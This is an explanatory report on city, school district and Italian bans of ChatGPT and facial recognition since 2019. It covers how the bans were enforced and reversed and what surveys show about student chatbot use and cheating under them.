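# What happened after local bans on ChatGPT and facial recognition

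## What was banned, by whom, and for how long

Since 2019, city councils, a state legislature, a police department and school districts in the United States, and a national regulator in Italy, have barred or halted the use of facial recognition or chatbots. Their rules differ considerably in whom they bind. Facial recognition software compares a face in one image with faces in others and estimates whether they belong to the same person. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, is a chatbot that writes text in answer to typed requests.

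School districts began blocking ChatGPT within weeks of its release. Los Angeles banned it in December 2022 and New York City blocked it in January 2023, and Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon followed (Mills Rodrigo, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, 2026). In New York, students and teachers could no longer open the chatbot on education department devices or networks (Chalkbeat, *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks*). The block did not cover students' own phones using mobile data.

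City bans on facial recognition apply mainly to government. In May 2019, San Francisco became the first US city to adopt one, and its ordinance covers the police and other municipal departments. Companies and private individuals in the city can still use the technology and share their camera footage with police during an investigation (Mehrotra, 2019, *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*). Portland, Oregon, went further in 2020. One ordinance covered the city's own bureaus, and a second barred private businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public.

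On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. The order placed no duty on users. OpenAI responded by closing ChatGPT to people in Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of the case.

### Terms

A *ban* forbids specified people or bodies to use a technology, with no end date unless the rule states one. A *moratorium* is a ban meant to be temporary, lasting for a set time or until its makers finish a review. A *suspension* is a regulator's order that a company stop an activity until it meets stated conditions, as in Italy.

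Officials and journalists use these words interchangeably. When the Milwaukee police gave up facial recognition in February 2026, the department said in the same statement that it would "voluntarily issue a moratorium" and that its chief would issue a directive "banning" the technology (WUWM, *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee*, 2026). The department named no end date or review, so the measure is a ban in the sense above. The word "suspended" can also mislead, because in April 2023 the Garante suspended its own order against OpenAI, which allowed ChatGPT to return to Italy.

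A *network filter* is software that stops devices on a school's network, or devices the school owns, from opening listed sites. District officials in Los Angeles told Dale (2026), in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, that they use a commercial product called Lightspeed, which blocks every website or app in its "AI tool" category on the district's Chromebook laptops. A *geoblock* is a company's refusal to serve users whose internet address appears to be in a given country. OpenAI geoblocked Italy. A *VPN*, or virtual private network, routes a user's traffic through another place so that the user appears to be there. For example, a user in Italy could appear to be in France. Using a VPN to get around a geoblock is one form of *circumvention*, which means continuing to use a banned technology by a route that the ban does not block or cover.

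Police use facial recognition in two main ways. In a *face search*, which happens after the event, an officer compares a photo of an unknown person, usually from a camera near a crime scene, with a database of known faces. *Live facial recognition* scans passers-by on camera and alerts someone when a face matches a watchlist. A legislature can permit one and forbid the other. New Orleans and Virginia both did roughly that in 2022 by allowing searches for investigations again while keeping a prohibition on facial recognition as a surveillance tool, according to the Security Industry Association's *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022).

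### Dates and durations

The table covers the best-known bans of 2019 to 2023 and three measures from 2026. For bans that have not ended, the duration is counted to early December 2026.

| Place and technology | Start | End | Duration | Who was bound | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, facial recognition | 14 May 2019 (council vote) | None known | Over seven years since the vote | City departments, including police | No known repeal |
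| Austin, facial recognition | 2020 | None known | About six years | City government, including police | No known repeal |
| Boston, facial recognition | 2020 | None known | About six years | City government, including police | No known repeal |
| Portland, Oregon, facial recognition | 2020 | None known | About six years | City government, including police; private businesses, in places open to the public | No known repeal |
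| New Orleans, facial recognition | 17 December 2020 (vote); in effect at the end of that month | 28 July 2022 (mayor signed the repeal) | About 19 months | City officials and agencies, including police | Lifted; rules on use replaced it |
| Virginia, facial recognition | 2021 | 2022 | About a year | Law enforcement | Lifted; rules on use replaced it |
| New York City schools, ChatGPT | 3 January 2023 (officials confirmed the block) | 18 May 2023 (chancellor announced the reversal) | About four and a half months | Students and staff, on department devices and networks | Ended |
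| Italy, ChatGPT | 30 March 2023 (order); public on 31 March | 28 April 2023 (access restored) | About four weeks | OpenAI | Ended |
| Milwaukee police, facial recognition | 6 February 2026 | None set | Ten months | The police department | In force |
| Los Angeles schools, generative AI | 2 September 2026 | End of the 2026–27 school year | One school year, as planned | All students, on district devices | In force |
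| New York City schools, generative AI | 10 September 2026 (first day of school) | End of the 2026–27 school year | One school year, as planned | Students from preschool to eighth grade, with limits in high school | In force |

Several of these dates depend on which event is counted. San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's council, voted on 14 May 2019, but the ordinance still needed a second reading the following week and was to take effect 180 days after that, which would be mid-November by Mehrotra's account.

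The start date for New York, 3 January 2023, is the day officials confirmed the block to reporters, so the filter may have gone up somewhat earlier. The end date is the day David Banks, then chancellor of the city's schools, published an essay, *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard* (2023), saying the system was "determined to embrace" the technology after a cautious start. Banks did not say when the filter would change. The block was never complete, because schools could request access to ChatGPT, which was on a list of restricted sites with YouTube, Netflix and Roblox.

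*Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the second order on ChatGPT from Italy's regulator, the Garante, records how the ban began. The Garante's president issued the first order alone, as a matter of urgency, on 30 March, and the full board ratified it on 8 April. The public learned of it on 31 March, when the news agency AGI reported in *Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) that it took immediate effect. The length of the ban depended on how fast OpenAI complied. Under the April order, the restriction would end on the day the company met seven requirements, mostly on privacy notices, users' rights over their data and an age check, and the company had until 30 April to meet them. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, about four weeks after the ban began.

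The New Orleans city council passed its ban on facial recognition by six votes to one, and the ban was due to take effect at the end of December 2020, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition*. Accounts differ on whether it ended in July or October 2022. The council voted on 21 July to restore the use of facial recognition in criminal investigations, and Mayor LaToya Cantrell signed the ordinance on 28 July, as the Security Industry Association recorded that week. But the ordinance required state and federal authorities to approve a policy before police could use the software, so October is most likely when police searches resumed.

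Milwaukee's ban is the only one in the table that a police department imposed on itself. On 6 February 2026, the day after a public meeting of the Fire and Police Commission, the department emailed the city's Common Council and other officials to announce the ban and say it would not acquire the technology (Brower, 2026, *The correct call*, a statement by a city alderman). The department can presumably withdraw the ban the way it adopted it, by internal directive. It had not done so by September, when Blake (2026) reported in *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers* that Milwaukee police no longer used facial recognition, though cases that had involved it were still in court.

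The two school measures of September 2026 differ in scope from the blocks of 2022 and 2023. The earlier New York block covered a single product and applied to teachers as well as students. The new rules apply to students and cover all generative AI, meaning any system that creates text, images, audio or other content on a user's instructions. New York's moratorium runs from 2-K, the city's program for two-year-olds, through eighth grade. It affects nearly 600,000 children, or two-thirds of enrollment, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Teachers may still plan lessons with AI, and there are exceptions for students with disabilities, multilingual learners and career programs such as computer science.

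New York's AI ban covers most high school classrooms as well as younger children, as Gould (2026) reported in *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* just before the term began. The high school exceptions are career programs, AI literacy lessons and five pilot projects, which the city has capped at 50,000 students.

Los Angeles's restriction covers every grade, an estimated 378,000 students, but only on district laptops and tablets or where a student signs in with a district profile. The district confirmed to K-12 Dive (2026) that the restriction would apply for the 2026–27 school year while officials review safeguards. Both cities have therefore adopted moratoriums in the strict sense, each with a review. A New York advisory coalition is to deliver recommendations in April 2027, according to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* (2026), and a Los Angeles committee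 is to report to its school board by the end of the school year.

Yu (2026) reported in *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* that by November Google had announced it would not let schools use its search engine unless they opted in to AI, and that the Los Angeles district was reviewing what to do. A district that wants to keep chatbots off its devices may find the same function built into a tool it doesn't want to block.

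### Which cases get noticed

The ChatGPT bans of 2023 ended within months in both New York and Italy. Of the seven facial recognition bans in the table, two have ended, those in New Orleans and Virginia. Milwaukee's ban had not been reversed, according to a September 2026 report. There is no known repeal in San Francisco, Austin, Boston or Portland, although that is weaker evidence than the Milwaukee report. A ban can also be amended without being repealed. Aaron Peskin, the San Francisco supervisor who sponsored the 2019 ordinance, expected from the start that the city would amend it.

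The mistaken summary arose because a repeal gives reporters a vote, a date and people on both sides willing to talk, while a ban that continues for another year gives them no reason to write. Banks reports more than 1,000 news articles about New York's ChatGPT block in under five months. Los Angeles had acted earlier, but the end of its ban is much harder to date. It lapsed sometime between August 2023 and 2026. Mills Rodrigo notes that in August 2023 the superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, was looking into a more permissive policy, and by 2026 students aged 13 and over could use approved AI tools after a lesson in digital citizenship.

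News coverage can make repeals seem more common than they are. Suppose twenty cities pass a ban and two later repeal it, a reversal rate of 10 percent. The national press covers both repeals but only three of the eighteen cities where the ban is still in place. A reader who follows the news closely then knows of five cities, two of which repealed their bans, and puts the reversal rate at 40 percent.

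The Security Industry Association, a trade group that favors rules on police use of facial recognition over prohibitions, wrote in July 2022 that the "tide is changing". It cited the New Orleans repeal, Virginia's new law, legislation in Alabama and Kentucky, and a vote in West Lafayette, Indiana, against a proposed ban. These developments were real, but the association did not mention Boston, Portland, Austin and San Francisco, which had not repealed their bans. Four years later, Milwaukee's police adopted a new ban.

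The same objection applies to the table, since these places were included largely because they are famous. They are not a representative sample of local bans, so the fact that two of the seven bans ended can't be used to estimate how often such rules fail. There may also be equally little news coverage when a ban lasts and when a district quietly drops it, as Los Angeles seems to have done.

An average that counts only finished bans will almost inevitably be too short, because it leaves out the long-lived bans that are still in force. For example, it would include New York's ban, which ended after four and a half months, but not San Francisco's, which has lasted seven years so far.

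## How school districts block AI tools, and why New York changed course twice

American school districts could block ChatGPT quickly because they already filtered the web. The federal Children's Internet Protection Act requires schools to protect students from harmful content online, and districts do this with network filters. In 2023, New York's officials only had to add ChatGPT to their list of blocked sites. In September 2026, they tried to remove generative AI from programs that pupils would keep using, which was harder.

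### What a filter can reach

When a student tries to open a site, the filter checks its address against the district's list of restricted sites and shows a refusal page if the address is listed. Staff can add sites one at a time, as New York did with ChatGPT, or block a whole category, as Los Angeles now does with AI tools. Blocking by category saves staff from having to add every new chatbot, but it relies on the filter's supplier to sort sites correctly. Students may still be able to open a chatbot that nobody has classified yet.

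The lookup happens either on the school's network or on the device. A network filter covers anything connected to the school's Wi-Fi, including a student's own phone. A filter installed on a school laptop keeps working when the student takes the laptop home. In Los Angeles the filter is also tied to the student's account, so it works on a family computer if the student signs in with a district profile. District officials told Dale that the same software can record students' use of each app to the second, and that they plan to share those figures with parents and teachers. They have no such record for students' phones.

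Schools can usually ask for exceptions, as they could under New York's 2023 block.

| How a student reaches an AI tool | Does the school's filter stop it? |
|---|---|
| School laptop on the school's network | Yes |
| School laptop at home | Yes, if the filter runs on the laptop itself |
| Own phone on the school's Wi-Fi | Yes |
| Own phone on mobile data | No |
| Family computer at home | No, unless the filter follows the student's school account |
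| AI feature inside a program the school permits | Usually not |

New York State's legislature passed a ban on cellphones in schools in 2025, which narrowed the gap left by phones. The city's 2026 rules therefore operate alongside a phone ban that did not exist in 2023, but neither measure affects what students do at home.

AI features inside permitted programs are a bigger problem than they were in 2023. A filter that works by address can block a whole site, but it generally can't remove one feature from a page. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, cites examples such as the design tools in Canva and PowerPoint, translation apps, and programs that read text aloud to students. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, told Klein that even the predictive text in a messaging app may now run on generative AI. Lee thinks that districts that say they are banning the technology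 probably mean they are turning off chatbots and tools that write a student's essay or solve a math problem.

Google Search is the hardest case, because it now shows an AI-written summary with its results by default. Los Angeles told students in September not to interact with the summary, although they would still see it. This is a serious gap in a ban meant to stop AI from doing schoolwork. Google's AI search features completed all 180 homework assignments that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested them on. At that point no parent, student or school administrator could turn the features off, according to the nonprofit's *What to Know About Google Turning On Gemini for Schools*.

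### New York's first ban and its reversal

Accounts differ on why New York blocked ChatGPT in January 2023. The city cited concerns about safety and accuracy, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Public Schools Allow ChatGPT Use After ‘Knee-Jerk’ Ban* (2023). In *New York City Does About-Face on ChatGPT in Schools*, Klein (2023) attributes the block to student cheating. David Banks, the chancellor, later wrote of "potential misuse" and educators' concerns.

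Officials may well have had all of these concerns, but a filter addresses some better than others. It can keep a chatbot's false or unsafe answers out of a lesson. It does much less to prevent cheating on homework, which students mostly do outside school and often on their own devices.

Banks announced the reversal in an essay on 18 May. He wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had led people to overlook what generative AI could do for students and teachers. He argued that students were already living with the technology and would need to understand it in their working lives. He also wanted its benefits shared fairly, so that it would not widen existing economic gaps.

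Banks's main evidence was that some of the city's teachers were already using AI well. At a middle school in Queens, students debated AI prejudice, asked ChatGPT questions and checked its answers for accuracy. Teachers there were trying AI for personalized lesson plans and grading papers. Banks said this school was one of many, and he promised teachers a toolkit, examples of successful use and a shared collection of what schools learned.

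Banks did not attribute the reversal to students getting around the filter, and his essay contains no figures on cheating or circumvention and no assessment of the block's effects. He described the initial caution as "justified", which fits poorly with the remark about knee-jerk fear. He seems to have thought that a block was reasonable for a few months, while officials learned about the technology, and a mistake after that.

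Leigh Ann DeLyser, who then ran CSforAll, a nonprofit that promotes computer science education, gave Klein another explanation. She said that seeing the technology used well in one school had given the city's leaders confidence that they could help less technical teachers use it without harming students' learning. This is plausible and fits the Queens example, but DeLyser was an outsider whose organization wanted more computing in schools.

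That October, Keith Krueger, who heads an association of school technology officials, made a more practical argument that Banks had not used. He said AI was probably in almost every product that schools bought, so districts needed to decide what to allow and what to ask their suppliers. That is a reason to doubt that blocking one website can achieve much.

It is also unclear whether the block ended completely in May. Klein asked the education department whether it would keep some restriction on ChatGPT and had no answer when the article ran. Klein (2023) reported in *180 Degree Turn* that by October the city had gone further and announced an AI Policy Lab, which was to work with about 15 other districts on questions such as when students might use ChatGPT for assignments.

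New York published preliminary guidance on AI in March 2026, nearly three years after the ban ended, and some schools had written their own policies while they waited, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC releases guidelines for AI in schools*. The country's largest school system had no citywide AI policy for most of that time.

### The other early bans

Soon after Los Angeles and New York imposed blocks, news reports described others in Baltimore by 6 January 2023, in Seattle by 24 January and in Oakland by 30 January. Mills Rodrigo writes that the early bans did not last, but gives New York and Los Angeles as the examples.

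Los Angeles changed course gradually. Its superintendent was reconsidering the ban by August 2023, three months after Banks's essay, and in March 2024 the district launched its own AI learning platform, Ed, which later failed. The district eventually replaced the block on everyone with an age limit and a required lesson.

Los Angeles banned ChatGPT before New York did, though Banks wrote that other districts would look to New York for guidance. Both districts were responding to the same product and the same press coverage. Few districts had a considered policy at this stage. When Krueger asked a group of California superintendents and technology officials in 2023 whether they had AI policies in place, few raised their hands, but nearly all did when he asked whether they were considering one.

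### The second change of course

In its March 2026 guidance, New York told teachers not to use AI for grading but set no limits by grade level. Students of any age could use AI in class if their school allowed it. Hidalgo (2026) therefore goes slightly too far in saying that the guidance "restricted nothing" in *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?*, an analysis for the civic technology group BetaNYC.

Parents objected, and Kelly Clancy, a New York mother, founded Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces, which pressed for a moratorium. More than half of the City Council signed a letter asking officials to halt the expansion of AI in classrooms. Council member Lincoln Restler said he had received dozens of complaints the previous year about children talking to AI programs to learn to read. In July the city told principals to stop buying software until it had settled its policy, according to Taitt in *No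 AI until high school*.

The mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and the new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, announced the moratorium on 2 September. The NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026) gives their reasons. Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school students, apart from research sponsored by companies that stood to profit. He also wanted to keep companies from mining children's data. Samuels argued that children learn by struggling with hard problems, so they don't learn when a program removes the struggle.

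Although the policy changed, both chancellors said that students would need to understand AI in their future jobs. For Banks, this was a reason to give students in general access to the technology. Samuels applied it to high school students and said younger children should first learn to read, write and reason. The two differed more clearly on grading. In 2023 Banks praised a school where teachers were trying AI for grading papers, but the city now forbids AI grading.

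Outsiders put more weight on politics. "Parents forced this," Hidalgo wrote. Klein described a national backlash against classroom technology in which seven states, some Republican-led and some Democratic-led, had passed laws on devices and digital tools in schools. These explanations are compatible with the officials' own, and Mamdani said the city had listened to parents. New York's mayor and chancellor had also changed since 2023. Neither Banks's essay nor the September announcement cited any measurement of what the first ban had achieved.

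### How the 2026 rules work

According to Hidalgo, New York still blocks ChatGPT, Claude and similar chatbots for students in every grade. It also bans companion chatbots, which offer emotional support, in every grade. The new part of the policy covers 38 educational programs that schools were already using. Schools may keep a program if its supplier can turn off the generative AI; otherwise, the city removes it. Ailish Brady, the mayor's senior adviser for education, said the city would switch off the AI features in products such as Amira, a reading tutor, and the programs of HMH, a large publisher of school materials.

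This gives the city less direct control than a filter does. District staff can block a website themselves, but they need a supplier to change what is inside its product. They also have to know which products contain generative AI. City officials had admitted having little hard data on how much AI schools were using, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026). New York reviews software before schools may use it, but the review currently covers data privacy and security. The school system says it is working to add checks for bias and for whether a product helps students learn.

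High school students in career programs may use AI only under a teacher's supervision. The cap on the five pilot projects, 50,000 students, works out at roughly one high school student in six. A school can run the pilots in at most five classes, and each student may take part in only one. New York City Public Schools gives the expected use of each tool:

| Pilot | What students do with it | Expected use per student |
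|---|---|---|
| Quill | Practice close reading and using evidence in English | 15 minutes a week |
| Edia | Get step-by-step coaching in math | 20 minutes a week, in class only |
| Brisk Teaching | Practice with texts or videos the teacher has chosen | 20 to 40 minutes a week |
| Playlab | Use apps made for an assignment and examine AI output for bias | 45 minutes a week, with two assignments a term |
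| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Develop AI projects on problems in their community | One class period a week |

All high school students must also complete two 45-minute lessons on how AI works and where it goes wrong. The rules for teachers did not change in September. Teachers may use AI to plan lessons and write messages, but not to grade work, monitor behavior or decide whether a student moves up a grade.

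The city announced no penalties. Reporters asked Mamdani whether schools would punish students who used AI and how the city would hold teachers to the rules. He said he trusted teachers, principals and superintendents to carry out the policy. Samuels said the city would keep helping teachers deal with AI use at home and pointed to conversations with parents.

Los Angeles relies on its web filter, so its 2026 measure is closer to the blocks of 2022 and 2023. The district's chief academic officer, Pia Sadaqatmal, called AI an emerging technology and said the district aimed to keep teaching and learning at the center of its decisions. The announcement surprised even school board members, who had voted in June to limit screen time and had set up a committee to recommend an AI policy. Staff revealed the block at that committee's first meeting. Its chair, Kelly Gonez, broadly agreed with the decision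 but did not expect the block to be permanent.

### Unfair, or too weak

Jean-Claude Brizard, a former New York teacher and principal who now leads the education nonprofit Digital Promise, called New York's policy a "knee-jerk reaction". Banks had criticized the first ban in much the same way. Brizard's main objection was about fairness. He told Klein in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (2026) that children in middle-income and wealthier families will learn to use AI at home, and that poorer children will fall behind if their schools don't teach it.

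Brizard's argument is stronger about teaching than about access, because many poorer children can already open a chatbot. Education Week's *Google has made Gemini broadly available in K-12* (2026) reports that nearly all of one educator's students already had access to Gemini, Google's chatbot, through their smartphones. The educator said that what mattered was who was learning to use AI. New York's required lessons on AI begin in high school, and Hidalgo found none for younger grades in the announcement. A child whose parents know little about AI could reach ninth grade without any instruction in it.

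On the other hand, many of the programs that New York restricted, such as reading tutors, were never meant to teach children about AI. If a reading tutor works, poorer pupils may lose the most when it is removed, because their families are less able to pay for a human tutor. The fairness objection to this part of the policy therefore depends on whether the products work, and Mamdani complained that most of the favorable research comes from the companies selling them.

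Clancy complained that the policy did too little because its limits on screen time are only recommendations after second grade, which schools can easily ignore. She objected even more to the pilots, which she said would make high school students "guinea pigs for big tech" before the city had set up proper safeguards. Parents and advocates had also asked for a two-year moratorium. Mamdani said the city would review the policy after one year and extend it if necessary.

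She is right about the screen-time limits, which the official rules only "recommend" for grades three to eight. Her claim that the guidance would not much change conditions for children is less convincing for the AI rules. If the city carries them out, disabling the AI in 38 programs, including some standard reading and math materials, would change what many pupils do in class.

Other critics cared more about how the decision was made. Keri Rodrigues, president of a national parents' organization, said officials had promised parents a say and then gave them a finished policy. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown University professor who studies technology and families, would rather leave such decisions to schools or communities than set one rule for a huge district. Jones still hoped a moratorium would give people time to work out how to build safe products for schools.

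### What has changed since September

Mamdani did not name the 38 programs when he announced the policy. Reporters at Chalkbeat, an education news site, obtained the list after more than a month of requests and contacted every company on it. Several said that their products did not use the kind of AI the city had prohibited and that they did not know why they were listed. Chalkbeat's *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026) reported in October that the list also included a chatbot the education department had developed itself.

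Lee had warned of some of this confusion in September, saying that generative AI is hard to separate from older kinds of software and that schools would keep meeting products the rules weren't written for. But the policy has had some effect. A handful of companies told Chalkbeat that they had switched off their AI features and that the city had then cleared their products for use. This modestly supports Clancy's earlier argument to Klein that restrictions can push companies to remove the most troubling features.

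In August, Google turned on Gemini for many school-age students, having previously limited it to those 18 and over. After parents and educators protested, the company announced on 3 November that it would turn off its AI features for school accounts until administrators chose to turn them on. *Google will cut off search access for students* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Google would also turn off Search until administrators turned it on, and that schools that declined the AI tools would lose Search as well. The company plans to start in January, according to LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools* (2026).

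Google's vice president for education, Chris Phillips, presented the change as giving schools control over AI in their classrooms. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (the US competition and consumer protection agency), accused the company of using its search monopoly to coerce schools into adopting AI. Administrators gain a choice they lacked in August, when nobody could turn off the AI in Search, but refusing is hard for a district whose students do their research with Google on school laptops. A small software company that wants to keep New York's business has good reason to switch off a feature when the city asks, but Google is by far the largest supplier of technology to American schools and much harder to replace.

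Los Angeles has since blocked Google's AI features, PBS News reported on 27 November 2026 in *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI*. The district made no formal announcement this time, and the move surprised parents and students, said Bridie Lee, a leader of Schools Beyond Screens LA, a group that campaigns against classroom technology. If the district keeps its block and Google enforces its terms, students will lose Google Search on their school accounts in January, about halfway through the moratorium.

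## Whether students kept using chatbots under a ban

Students almost certainly kept using chatbots while their schools blocked them, because the blocks of 2022 and 2023 did not cover phones on mobile data or most home computers. How far the blocks reduced use is much less clear. No published study seems to isolate that effect, and neither New York nor Los Angeles appears to have measured student use before, during or after its first ban. The available evidence is mostly national and indirect.

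### How far use has spread

The Pew Research Center has surveyed US teenagers about AI and schoolwork since 2023. That year, 13 percent had used ChatGPT for school (Small, 2026, *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now ‘Normal’*), and in 2024, 26 percent had (The Star, 2026, *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds*). By autumn 2025, 54 percent had used a chatbot for help with schoolwork (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *How Teens Use and View AI*, Pew Research Center).

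Small describes the latest rise as a doubling in one year, but Pew asked about ChatGPT alone in 2024 and about chatbots in general in 2025. Some of the increase may therefore come from teens who used other products.

Surveys by other organizations mostly give higher figures. RAND, a research organization, found that students' use of AI for homework rose sharply during 2025. eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow* (2026) and MeriTalk SLG covered the finding. The College Board, which runs the SAT college entrance exam, published the highest figure. The most recent figure comes from Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), for which the polling group NORC interviewed teenagers last spring.

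| Source | Date | Who answered | What they had used | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, in Small | 2023 | US teenagers | ChatGPT, for school | 13% |
| Pew, in The Star | 2024 | US teenagers | ChatGPT, for schoolwork | 26% |
| College Board | End of the 2024–25 school year | High school students | Generative AI tools, for schoolwork | 84% |
| Pew, in McClain and colleagues | 25 September to 9 October 2025 | 1,458 teens aged 13 to 17 | Chatbots, for help with schoolwork | 54% |
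| RAND, in MeriTalk SLG | May and December 2025 | Middle school to college students (1,214 respondents) | AI, for homework | 48%, then 62% |
| Common Sense Media | 30 April to 14 May 2026 | 1,017 teens aged 13 to 17 | AI tools, for schoolwork | 70% |

Differences in wording and age probably explain much of the gap between 54 and 84 percent in the same year. "Generative AI tools" is a broader category than chatbots, and high school students are older on average than Pew's sample. Trends within one organization's surveys are therefore more informative than comparisons between organizations.

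Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 and found that 86 percent used AI, though that figure includes uses unrelated to school.

In the spring 2026 survey, 70 percent of teens used AI for schoolwork and 23 percent said their school banned it. These totals aren't enough to tell whether students kept using AI under a ban, because the 30 percent who did not use it could include every student at a school with a ban. To rule that out, researchers have to check how much the two groups overlap.

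### Students with and without a ban

*Schools Are Banning AI. Students Are Using It Anyway*, published by University of Southern California researchers through the newsletter psychoftech, compares students' AI use in schools with and without bans. In November 2025 the researchers surveyed 348 teenagers from a nationally representative set of households. About a third said their school banned students from using AI entirely. Two-thirds of the whole sample used AI for schoolwork, and use was equally common in schools with and without bans. The share who used it to generate writing for homework did not vary with school policy either.

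This is fairly good evidence against a large effect on total use, but a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. With about 116 teens in schools with bans and 232 in the others, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is roughly 11 percentage points. If a ban cut use from 66 to 58 percent, the difference would be well within that margin.

Schools also choose whether to ban AI. If those with the heaviest use were the most likely to ban it, a ban could have reduced use even if students at schools with and without bans used AI equally afterwards. The researchers asked students about the rules, and students may get them wrong. In Common Sense Media's survey, 35 percent of teens did not know or did not understand their school's rules on AI. Schools may also differ in whether they back up a rule with a network filter.

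Students have more reason to deny using AI if their school forbids it, so dishonest answers would probably make bans look more effective than they are. The survey still found no difference in reported use between schools that forbid AI and schools that allow it.

To get around this reluctance, the researchers also asked how often teens' friends used AI for schoolwork, "even when they are not supposed to". Over 40 percent said that most or all of their friends did. Teens have less reason to lie about friends than about themselves, but they may guess wrongly, and several may be describing the same friend.

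### What students did when they met a block

In a Common Sense Media survey, 44 percent of the 665 teens who used AI for schoolwork had found an AI tool blocked on a school network or device. Of those, 59 percent had used a personal device to reach AI instead. That works out to about a quarter of the teens who used AI for schoolwork, or 18 percent of all teens.

The 59 percent excludes teens who gave up using AI for schoolwork after running into a block, because they would not be among the 665. The Common Sense Media questionnaire has instructions to skip two other questions for non-users, but not this one, so the organization probably has non-users' answers. Those answers would show how many teens had run into a block and did not use AI for schoolwork, although some of them might never have wanted to.

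*Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), Common Sense Media's press release for the survey, says that bans "don't seem to be closing AI safety gaps". The Common Sense Media institute that released the survey gets some of its funding from makers of the technologies it evaluates, though it says it has full editorial control. Common Sense Media also launched a digital literacy curriculum the same day, so it had a product to promote as an alternative to bans.

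Students who got around a block by switching to a personal device often broke no rule. New York's 2023 block did not forbid a student from asking ChatGPT at home to explain a chapter. A student who opened it on a phone in class may have broken the school's phone rules. One who handed in a chatbot's essay as their own work was cheating, with or without the block. Survey results that cover only chatbot use for "schoolwork" don't distinguish between these three cases.

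### Web traffic

Traffic data avoid the problem of self-reporting. *Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* (2026) compares ChatGPT activity during term time and summer, on the reasoning that schoolwork explains most of the difference. The data come from Google Trends, which tracks searches, and Similarweb, a company that tracks website visits. Both companies have commercial interests, since Similarweb sells its estimates and Google makes a rival chatbot, but the two measures matched closely in all 15 states where both were available.

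In 2023 and 2024, ChatGPT activity during the school year was more than 50 percent above the summer average. Students were therefore using it heavily for school in the year when several large districts blocked it. But the data cover whole states and metropolitan areas, so they don't show whether the users were New York City pupils, suburban pupils or college students, or whether they used ChatGPT in class or at home.

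The seasonal gap disappeared in 2025. According to the study, this was because personal use surged, making schoolwork a smaller share of ChatGPT's traffic, and it is unlikely that students had stopped using it. The same method would therefore be of little use for judging the 2026 restrictions.

The study mainly tested whether high school test scores were lower in areas with more school-related use, and it found no meaningful effect in either direction. If that is right, even a ban that greatly reduced use might not change average scores, at least at the levels of use seen up to 2024. Some students could still have learned less, with their losses offset by other students' gains.

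Filter logs would be more precise than either source because they can record each attempt to open a blocked site on a school device, but neither city appears to have published any. Companies that sell filters hold similar records, but they have an interest in showing that students try to reach forbidden sites and that the product stops them. Fewer visits on school laptops could also mean that students had moved to their phones.

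### Cheating

Surveys that ask about permission come closer to measuring broken rules. The Fordham Institute, an education think tank, surveyed US high school students for a report published in November 2026. Just over three-quarters admitted to misusing technology during school hours (Modan, 2026, *Majority of students report misusing tech during school hours*). According to the education blogger Jacobs, 22 percent had used AI without their teacher's permission. One in four had used AI on a test (Davis, 2026, *Cell Phone Ban in Schools and AI Cheating*).

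Questions about classmates produce much higher numbers. In Pew's 2025 survey, 59 percent of teens said that students at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often. This figure reflects reputation as much as behavior, because a few well-known cheats can lead hundreds of students to give that answer. Among teens who had used chatbots for schoolwork, the figure was 76 percent. They may know more about how their classmates use chatbots, or they may assume that others behave as they do.

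These figures all date from after ChatGPT's release, so they cannot show whether students cheat more than they used to or have only changed their methods. The share of teachers who reported students for using AI rose from 48 percent in 2022–23, the school year of ChatGPT's release, to 63 percent in 2023–24, according to Intelligibberish's *AI in Education* (2026), an article on an anonymous website. The rise could reflect more cheating, greater suspicion among teachers, or wider use of detection software.

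*Little Impact* reviews a study of more than a million pieces of academic writing from before and after ChatGPT's release. Quality improved after the release, mainly among the weakest writers. This suggests that chatbot use was widespread, though some of those students may have had permission.

### Catching students, and accusing the wrong ones

New York teachers told Gould that AI use on homework was widespread but hard to prove. When students work at home, their teachers usually see only the finished assignment.

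Many teachers use AI-text detectors, programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a passage, often from how predictable the wording is. Intelligibberish cites a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, in which 68 percent of middle and high school teachers said they used detectors. It also cites an analysis of how often detectors wrongly label human-written essays as AI. The average rate was 5.1 percent for essays by US students and 61.3 percent for essays by Chinese students. A likely reason is that people writing in a second language tend to use simpler, more predictable wording.

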